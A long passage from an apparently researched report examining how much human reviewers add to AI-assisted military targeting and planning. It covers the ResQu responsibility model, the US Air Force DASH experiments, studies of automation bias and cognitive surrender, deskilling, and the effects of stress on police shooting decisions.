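| 10 | Shared for 8 of the errors | 1.8 | 49.5 | 27.5 |

If all errors counted equally, the check would be worth having only in the first case, where it cuts the total from 100 to 75. The total rises from 100 to 127 in the second case and from 10 to about 53 in the third.

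But killing a civilian is a worse error than rejecting a real target. Staff can often reconsider a rejected target and strike it the next day, whereas a civilian's death is permanent, and the civilian had no say in the decision. The harm from rejecting a real target also depends on what the enemy does next, and there may be other ways to prevent it.

This doesn't mean that a wrong strike is infinitely worse than a missed target, since then no strike with any chance of error could be justified. The rejected target might be a launcher that kills forty people in a town that night. The harm from wrong strikes also varies, because some hit an empty shed and others a full block of flats. So someone has to decide how many missed targets to accept in order to avoid one wrong strike. If the answer is ten, the check prevents enough wrong strikes to justify the sound targets it rejects in the third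 row of the table, but not in the fourth. A single accuracy figure that adds both kinds of error together sets the number at one, possibly without anyone having chosen it.

### Measuring the person's contribution

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure how much a person adds to decisions made with a machine. They call this share *causal responsibility*. It refers to the person's influence over the result, not to blame or the duties an institution assigns them.

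Let Y be the machine's classification ("target" or "not a target") and X the person's decision (engage or abort). Then:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a decision X with several possible outcomes, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each outcome. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the officer's decision that remains once the machine's classification, Y, is known. The formula gives this remaining uncertainty as a fraction of the original.

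Suppose the software labels half of all buildings as targets. If the officer always follows it, her score is 0, since anyone who sees the label can predict her decision. If she follows it 99 times in 100, whichever label it gives, her score is about 8%. If she follows it 90 times in 100, her score is about 47%. If she ignores the software and tosses a coin, her score is 100%.

The coin toss shows the measure's main limit, that it counts good and bad influence alike. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't determine how responsible someone was for a particular strike.

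To apply the formula to a weapon system, Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, a standard model of how well someone can tell a signal from noise. They imagine an environment that contains targets and lookalikes. The *sensitivity* of a person or machine is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for targets and the average reading for lookalikes. With a balanced threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means getting about 69% of cases right, and 2.3 means about 87%.

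The model also includes the exchange rate between the two kinds of error. The best policy is to engage when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a lookalike:

β = (share of lookalikes / share of targets) × (cost of a wrong engagement / cost of a missed target)

In Douer and Meyer's main numerical example, 20% of the objects are targets and the cost ratio is 2/3, so β is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. This cost ratio makes a missed target one and a half times as bad as a wrong engagement, which is a strange choice if the lookalikes are civilians. If a wrong engagement were twenty times as bad as a missed target, β would be 80. Douer and Meyer say that users of the model could assign a very high cost to misclassifying a civilian. They also report that their conclusions hold when these values change, as long as the values are the same for the person and the machine.

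The main result is that the person's share of responsibility depends largely on how her sensitivity compares with the machine's. Her share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive as she is, she is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is roughly 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what she can work out herself.

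The model does not include time, so the score is the same whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. In both cases, she has the same information and the final say.

### What happened in the laboratory

The formula predicts what a perfectly rational person would do. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested it on students at Tel Aviv University who played factory inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and judged whether it belonged to a group of short ones (intact items) or long ones (defective items). The groups overlapped in length, so some errors were unavoidable. A red or green square showed an automated system's classification.

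In the first experiment, the researchers gave half of the 60 students an easy version of the task and the other half a hard one, by changing how much the groups overlapped. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one, and had 50 practice trials with each before the 50 that counted. In the table of results, the person's sensitivity is the level the researchers set, and the last column shows how well the person and system did together.

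| Person's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Joint sensitivity (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 (1.3) |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 (2.3) |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 (2.3) |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 (3.0) |

The person improved on the system in three of the four cases. The best joint result came from accurate people with an accurate system, because each could correct some of the other's mistakes. But when less accurate people worked with the accurate system, their joint sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability. The students' measured responsibility was almost four times the predicted level, and their extra influence made the decisions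 worse.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite a similar finding by Rieger and Manzey. An automated aid helped people under time pressure, but they still did worse with the aid than the aid did alone. The paper also cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid can make people perform worse than they would unaided once its reliability drops below about 70–75%.

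In the second experiment, 30 new students did the hard version of the task with two accurate systems. One balanced its errors as the students would have wanted. The other had a threshold that let hardly any defective items through but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. Its red light was right only about half the time, but its green light was right 99% of the time. The model predicted that the students should rely much less on this second system, with a responsibility of 73%, compared with 12% for the balanced one. Their measured responsibility was 85% with the second system and 43% with the balanced one. The students were right to doubt the second system's red light, but they also second-guessed its green light.

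Similarly, software that an army has tuned never to miss a launcher will flag many lorries. A human reviewer can still be useful even if she is worse than the software at telling the two apart, because she puts more weight on sparing the lorry drivers. If those in charge agree with her, though, it might be simpler to change the software's threshold for flagging a vehicle.

The students also got feedback after every trial and still misjudged when to defer to the accurate system. An officer who rarely learns who was in a bombed building seems unlikely to judge this better. But sorting rectangles is very different from deciding whether to bomb a building, and most of the students were engineering undergraduates, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to officers' decisions.

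### If the machine is much better

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile." They think that if the machine is far better than the person, a designer has to choose between removing the person and limiting the automation. The compromise is to keep a human approver who satisfies the regulations but changes almost nothing, and who may be blamed for results she barely influenced.

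Their calculation favours the human by assuming that the person is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and sees evidence uncorrelated with the machine's, such as an optical image where the machine uses an electromagnetic signal. An officer with a worse view of the machine's own footage would have even less to add. Douer and Meyer use an example from Horowitz and Scharre in which an operator alone in a room presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. He approves every shot, but his contribution is insignificant because he has no other information.

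But a low score isn't a sufficient reason to remove the approver. If the officer departs from the software's verdict once in a hundred cases, her score is about 8% no matter which cases they are. She is well worth keeping if they are the ones where the software has misclassified a school as a barracks, but she is doing harm if they are random.

Douer and Meyer also predict that future weapons will "almost certainly" be better than people at distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but their experiments don't test this. The case for removing the approver depends heavily on that prediction being right, and on the machine being better where an army uses it.

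### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has reported a large advantage for machines in a different task, planning how to use its forces. It ran the first experiment in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many "valid" solutions.

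DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, dealt with matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave a more cautious account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, and so harder for a reviewer to catch.

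In DASH 3, in September 2025, software beat humans on quality as well as speed, according to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Software from six companies and one military team competed with American, Canadian and British personnel to write courses of action, such as plans for moving aircraft to new bases or for a bomber's route and support. The best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes.

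Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or what criteria they used, though the article says the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2, which paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon although the sky was cloudy. So "valid" seems to have meant roughly that the plan could work. DASH 3 didn't fully test even that, because the simulation couldn't properly include weather. Staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

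The comparison between 97% and 48% also put the humans at a disadvantage. The 97% is the best software's result, while the 48% is typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said the organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The software received the same briefing, but the company behind the best result had reformatted all of it for its system beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

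The result still has some value, because war also brings unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and software that retains the briefing has an advantage there. The Air Force has continued the series. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a later experiment, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another that gathered data on operators' workload.

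The published results are very limited evidence of whether the software can make lethal decisions well. In DASH 2, the software matched weapons to targets that someone had already identified, so its score doesn't show whether it could distinguish a command post from a civilian building. Neither official account mentions civilian harm as part of the scoring. A plan to bomb a school could be viable in this sense if the aircraft had enough fuel and the weapon suited the weather.

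Claude's remedy for bad plans was to have a human check them. This could work well for the infrared weapon, since a planner with a weather forecast that the software didn't use has separate evidence for catching its errors. But the number of plans would be a problem. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and at five minutes each, one company's output would take 500 hours to review. Staff could limit their review to the few plans they meant to use, but if the software ranks the plans, its ranking largely determines which ones they check. Neither Henley nor the U.S. Department of War reports how often the software's plans were valid before and after human review, a comparison that would show whether the check helped.

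## How far do people follow AI advice when deciding whether to shoot?

In 2003, Patriot air defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the software that tracks objects in the air and distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated decision aid made a mistake and an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings helped the mistake go uncorrected.

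These accidents may show the danger of trusting machines too much, as people often say, but a crew that leaves a system on its usual settings could also just be following its army training. It's hard to tell how much a crew's trust contributed to an accident, because nobody knows what the crew would have done with different advice. Researchers can get closer to an answer by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

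### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or giving a machine's output too much weight, can lead to two kinds of mistake. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that people make an error of *commission* when they follow a wrong recommendation despite conflicting evidence, even evidence they can see for themselves. The officer in the operations room would make this error if she saw washing on the roof but approved the strike because the label read "command post". People make an error of *omission* when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The officer would make this error if a school bus stopped outside the building and she didn't react because the software hadn't flagged it.

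Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give a machine's output less weight than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, attribute the Vincennes shootdown to too little trust, as Heller does. In their account, the crew was under extreme stress and rejected a correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

A single mistake doesn't demonstrate either tendency. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and she can't tell which cases the aid gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, including when it is wrong. To interpret how often people follow wrong advice, we also need to know how good the advice was overall and what they had reason to believe about it.

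### Whether people can see for themselves

Two experiments gave people control of a simulated weapon and found almost opposite results. In one, most people gave up their own judgement when a robot contradicted them, even though its advice was random. In the other, AI labels made no measurable difference.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) framed the robot experiment as a series of drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded all the volunteers beforehand that mistakes could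 kill children.

The robot agreed with the volunteer in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the volunteer was right. In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, volunteers' initial identifications were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, volunteers changed their identification in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. They changed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates, 62% in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

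Random advice made people do worse than guessing because they accepted two-thirds of the robot's objections, and about two-thirds of its objections were wrong. Someone who is right 65% of the time will also be right in about 65% of the rounds where a random adviser disagrees.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one, and a plain machine whose verdict appeared in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time. This is relevant to targeting software, which usually has no face or voice. The robot's perceived ability mattered more, since people who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Volunteers deferred less often if their first answer had been "civilian", which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

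Dobos and colleagues tested 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played the gunner of a remote weapon, covering teammates on a reconnaissance mission. Participants watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared. They could shoot the stranger by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong.

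Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more. In one set of clips, the cadets were far more likely to shoot him when he held a camera than to hold fire when he held a rifle. There is no sign that correct labels prevented any of these mistaken shootings.

Labels may still have an effect. The cadets made fewer than a thousand decisions, and the researchers split these across four statistical models. In one of the most precise estimates, the effect of correct labels is zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could have raised a 50% chance of deciding correctly to roughly 60%. The study would probably still have detected an effect as large as the one Holbrook and colleagues found.

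Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and they think some may have ignored the labels for that reason. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers in the drone experiment were also told that their robot was fallible. A more important difference is probably what people could see. The cadets could watch the stranger throughout, while the drone volunteers had to rely on their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. On average, volunteers who stuck to their answer had rated their initial confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who changed it.

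Horowitz and Kahn found a similar effect within a single experiment, in which people identified aircraft with the help of advice. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where they saw less of the aircraft and had less time. The difference was only about 3.5 percentage points, though, so the visibility of the evidence can't be the full explanation either.

The officer can see the picture, as the cadets could, but a roof is harder to interpret than a rifle because it shows very little about what people use the building for. If she can't interpret what she sees, she may be nearly as dependent on the label as the volunteers were on the robot.

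### What people know about the adviser

If people relied on advice only as much as it deserved, telling them how reliable it was should strongly affect how often they followed it. Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They also randomized whether its advice was right.

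Participants changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice, whereas the much higher figures from the drone experiment count only rounds in which the robot contradicted people. Advice that is randomly right half the time will contradict people in about half the rounds, so if hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed with them, participants changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

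People were less than two percentage points more likely to switch if the adviser was described as well tested. They followed the human slightly more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, and the AI slightly more often when they were still in testing, so they showed no simple preference for machines. Some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone when a task is difficult. Holbrook and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out because it had no human adviser for comparison.

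Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and expected people with a little background to be the most overconfident in AI. Consistent with this, the estimated chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle of the range, and fell to 16% for those with the most. But these figures include switches on both right and wrong advice, so a lower rate could mean that people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice.

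Many of the participants also had little reason to trust their own judgement. In the practice rounds, with a clear view and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to accept a suggestion from an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively, and the participants had no way of knowing that the advice was worthless.

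People's stated trust in AI can also be a poor guide to how they use it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot's advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

This result may not contradict the drone experiment, because the two studies asked the robot for different things. A person can refuse to let a machine decide whether killing is right and still accept its identification of an enemy. In the drone experiment, people who accepted the robot's identification generally acted on it when deciding whether to fire. An officer who strongly believes that humans should make moral decisions could defer to a machine in the same way without noticing, because the label "command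 post" looks like a plain fact.

### Whether training helps

Members of the public are a poor substitute for military personnel, who have practised the task and expect to use such systems at work. Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were also 25 or under and had been to university.

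Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could still check the AI's answer against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. These figures may understate automation bias, because they include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it.

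The cadets also paid more attention than the matched members of the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate for both. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the gap, but their comparison can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also knew more about AI, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. The statistical model controls for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. So the cadets' advantage probably comes from something else, which could be their training, the kind of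 person who goes to West Point, or how seriously they took the survey.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds counted, while cadets accepted wrong advice in only 4% and the public in only 9%. The rejection figure, which would make algorithm aversion by far the more common problem, is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if they switched to it. Their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what we would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. In that case, a cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed would seem to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

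Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, measured both errors more directly. Their participants were 36 active-duty US personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. In a realistic simulation, software circled possible targets, and the participants had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and flagged some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems already in service.

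The operators accepted 21% to 27% of the false cues, depending on the session, and rejected 17% to 22% of the valid ones. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonably well calibrated, but these trained specialists still accepted about one false cue in four, even though they could zoom in, measure the object and adjust the contrast.

The aid also didn't help the operators find more targets. When alert, they found 79% of the main targets both with and without it. This is consistent with Douer and Meyer's laboratory finding that people often don't get the full benefit of a decision aid.

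These operators did the work for a living, which makes the study a better guide to military practice than the surveys. But they were searching for objects on the sea floor, and their own decisions didn't kill anyone. People who approve strikes could respond quite differently, partly because they work in teams and under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures can cause excessive reliance by telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual operator is biased. Horowitz and Kahn describe a similar problem in the Patriot accidents, and experiments on individuals don't test for it.

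### The effort of checking

People may follow wrong advice even when they have everything they need to reject it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 1,372 people. The tasks were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, taken from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test rather than a military setting. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

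Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. They used it on more than half the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

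According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by much less, presumably because people didn't always ask the chatbot and some would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool for a limited job, such as a sum on a calculator, because the person hands over the whole judgement. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, and among those less inclined towards effortful thinking.

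The puzzles help to explain why the Australian cadets ignored their labels. Both the cadets and the puzzle-solvers had the evidence in front of them, but the cadets could use it with much less effort. Looking at what a man is holding takes a moment, and the cadets had to look at him anyway to aim. Checking a chatbot's answer to a puzzle means solving the puzzle, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Targeting software may be more like the chatbot, because an officer who wants to verify a nomination might have to go through hours of footage that the software has already sorted.

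A time limit makes checking even harder. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, and they applied it in their second experiment, where the same pattern persisted. A correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, and a faulty one made them less accurate. But people had also followed wrong answers in the first experiment, without time pressure. If the officer had ten minutes instead of ninety seconds, she would have time to check the label, but she might still not check it.

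In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. This may have made them somewhat less likely to surrender their judgment to the chatbot, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Someone approving the use of lethal force has a much stronger motive to avoid mistakes than a small payment, but is less likely to get prompt and reliable feedback.

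The sonar study examined the effects of severe tiredness, which is different from acute stress. The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, the first at seven in the morning and the last at seven the next morning. Their stated trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, but they accepted false cues and rejected valid ones at about the same rates throughout. They also became more confident in their false alarms. This is worrying because the navy uses the confidence rating to help decide what to send to investigate or neutralise an object.

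Fatigue might still have affected how much the software helped, since the operators never worked without it when they were tired. They also got more practice as the night went on, which could have hidden some of the effects of tiredness. Smith and colleagues think the operators probably kept finding targets because of their expertise rather than the software.

A machine's accuracy also affects how carefully people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense if checking takes effort, because someone who has checked 200 correct labels has gained little from it. A reviewer who catches 70% of a mediocre system's mistakes might therefore catch a much smaller share of a very good system's mistakes.

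The opposite can happen when a system often raises false alarms. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people controlling a simulated drone responded less readily to an alarm that was frequently wrong. They also cite work by Madhavan and colleagues, who found that people lost trust in an aid that missed easy targets, even though it made no mistakes on difficult ones. In both cases, people reacted to mistakes they could see. If a targeting system mostly makes mistakes that nobody notices, its users have no reason to become more careful.

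People deciding whether to kill may have a further motive for deferring to the machine. Dobos and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which people let a machine decide, often unconsciously, so that they will feel less guilt if the outcome is terrible. This is plausible, but the experiments so far provide little direct evidence for it. The drone volunteers were more reluctant to accept the robot's opinion when doing so meant reclassifying civilians as enemies. They also knew that nobody would die, so they had much less guilt to avoid.

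Most of these experiments also differ from the officer's situation in the order of events. In the drone and aircraft tasks, people gave their own answer before hearing the advice, whereas the officer sees the label, the score and the picture together. She may never form a view independent of the software's, so experiments that count changes of mind quite possibly underestimate how much a label influences someone who sees it from the start.

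### Losing the skill

Relying on a machine might also reduce the reviewer's own ability, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls one version of this *moral deskilling*. As Dobos and colleagues present the argument, making ethical decisions is a skill that people develop and keep through practice. It involves noticing which features of a situation matter morally, weighing them, reaching an overall judgement and acting on it. If software does these tasks for military personnel, they get less practice and the skill gradually weakens.

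Personnel will still need moral judgement, because a system may fail, encounter a situation it can't handle or recommend something clearly wrong. By then, the people who are supposed to step in may no longer be able to judge the case themselves. Dobos and colleagues add that personnel need moral judgement after they leave the armed forces.

The argument applies to some uses of software more than others. An officer who lets a program sort her footage and then spends an hour deciding whether a strike would be proportionate may be getting more moral practice than before. An officer who approves eighty target nominations in a shift is probably getting little. People who start their careers with the software may also never acquire the skill.

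There is some evidence that professionals can lose other skills in this way. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research by Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who used AI during endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera). It suggests that repeatedly deferring to the AI's recommendations can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. This is a useful parallel for analysts who learn to find vehicles or launchers in images, since they also have to spot something small in a large amount of visual material.

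People can also adopt an AI's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made a systematic error. In the third, those who had worked with the AI kept making its error after the researchers removed the AI, and they extended the error to ambiguous items. The paper suggests that they had learned a new rule from the AI's output, because people who were merely out of practice should have gradually improved.

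A target reviewer who has learned from the software will tend to miss the same errors it does. This could be worse than an ordinary loss of skill, which would make her miss more errors of every kind. Even separate evidence, such as a patrol report, might help less than expected, because she would interpret it by the same faulty rule the software used.

Neither line of research measured moral judgement, so Vallor's argument still rests largely on an analogy with other skills. Testing it directly would be difficult because there are no agreed right answers about whether a strike justifies the deaths it causes, so officers are as hard to score as machines. An army could therefore lose this skill without its usual performance measures showing a decline.

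## What does stress do to a person deciding whether to fire?

The volunteers, cadets and sonar operators who took advice from machines in those experiments were not being shot at. People deciding whether to fire in a war may fear for their own lives or for troops who depend on them, and fear affects what they notice and how they choose.

### From threat to response

Acute stress begins with an appraisal, a quick and often unconscious judgement of how dangerous a situation is and whether one can cope with it. Two people can appraise the same event differently. *Gaze Control and Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress in Active-Duty Police Officers* (Murray, Lewinski and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which people who see a task as a threat become distractible and perform worse than people who see it as a challenge they can meet.

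Suppose the officer in the operations room hears that a patrol near the building has come under fire. Within seconds, her sympathetic nerves speed up her heart and prompt her adrenal glands to release adrenaline. A related chemical, noradrenaline, makes her more alert. A slower response starts at the same time. Her hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to release a second hormone into the blood. The second hormone makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol.

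Cortisol takes minutes to build up and usually peaks about half an hour after the stress begins. The cortisol from this alarm will therefore hardly affect a decision she makes in the next ninety seconds, but it could affect later ones in her shift.

These responses have several effects on thinking:

- Attention narrows. Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2019), in *Stress-Activity Mapping*, explain that attending to a threat leaves less attention for everything else, so a police officer may not see a suspect drop his weapon.
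- Working memory, which holds a few pieces of information while a person uses them, often gets worse. The officer may find it harder to compare the label on her screen with something an analyst told her ten minutes ago.
- Habit gains ground on deliberation. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, cite laboratory research in which noradrenaline and cortisol-like hormones shifted people from pursuing a goal to following a routine.
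- People stop looking for alternatives sooner. In an experiment that *Stress-Activity Mapping* describes, people under threat of electric shock tended to answer before they had considered all the options.

An officer with eighty target nominations to review on a quiet night has a heavy workload but may feel no threat, although she might if she falls behind. In war, acute stress often accompanies heavy workload, fatigue and trauma, so it is hard to tell how much the stress contributed to a mistake.

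### Police officers under attack

Much of the evidence on stress and shooting comes from police officers, because researchers can put them in a realistic scenario, give them a simulated weapon and count their mistakes. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 such studies that tracked where people looked.

The most relevant study is *Shoot or don't shoot*, an experiment by Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012). They showed 36 officers videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In one version of the test, a "shootback cannon" could hit the officers with small plastic bullets. According to a review by Li and Cui, switching on the cannon raised the rate at which officers shot unarmed suspects from 11.81% to 18.29%. That is an increase of about half, though Li and Cui describe it as "nearly doubling".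 With the cannon on, the officers also fired sooner at armed suspects and hit them less often.

The main change was that the officers fired on weaker evidence than before. The cannon didn't measurably change where they looked or for how long. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them. Li and Cui add that the officers took about 380 milliseconds to shoot an unarmed suspect and about 461 to shoot an armed one, which suggests that they sometimes started to fire before they had taken in what the suspect was holding. The timing alone doesn't establish this, since people make more errors when they hurry in almost any fast task. But this explanation fits the unchanged gaze, and Nieuwenhuys's team found a similar rise in mistaken shootings, from 9.74% to 16.51%, in a later experiment with 57 officers.

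Other studies did find changes in how people used their eyes. In Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans's pilot study, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), seven officers blinked about three times as often when facing an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges, though their eyes were still open more than 97% of the time. Li and Cui also describe an experiment in which a suspect pulled out either a gun or a phone. Rookies shot him in 61.5% of the phone trials and elite officers in 18.2%. The rookies often glanced at their own weapon just before firing, when they should have been looking at his hand.

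Li and Cui's review reports that police officers' shooting accuracy fell from 85.16% to 80.10% in a test where someone fired back at them. The original study is Landman, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2016), *The impact of personality traits and professional experience on police officers’ shooting*, which compared regular officers, officers who wanted to join a specialised arrest unit, and members of that unit. A fall of five percentage points is plausible, but the exact figures are doubtful because Li and Cui also report that, under pressure, the arrest unit scored 81% and the regular officers 54%. If all these numbers measured the same thing, the officers hoping to join the unit would have had to score about 99% for the average to reach 80.10%.

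The most dramatic figure in the review is a rise in heart rate from about 86 to 181 beats a minute over the whole of a simulated scenario lasting about 15 minutes. Murray and colleagues sent 44 officers, in pairs, to a staged car crash where an angry driver, played by an actor, eventually opened fire. The scenario also included a fast drive round a slalom course. The officers' hearts were already beating faster before they met the driver, so the attack can't explain the whole rise.

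Murray and colleagues divided the officers into two groups by how efficiently they scanned the scene. About 85% of the efficient group returned fire, compared with 50% of the other group, although heart rates rose similarly in both. Heart rate therefore seems to predict performance poorly. The efficient group also had more tactical training and had been awake for about an hour less, so their gaze may not explain the difference. Every officer faced an attacker in the scenario, so the results can't show whether stress made anyone shoot an innocent person. The company Force Science supported the research.

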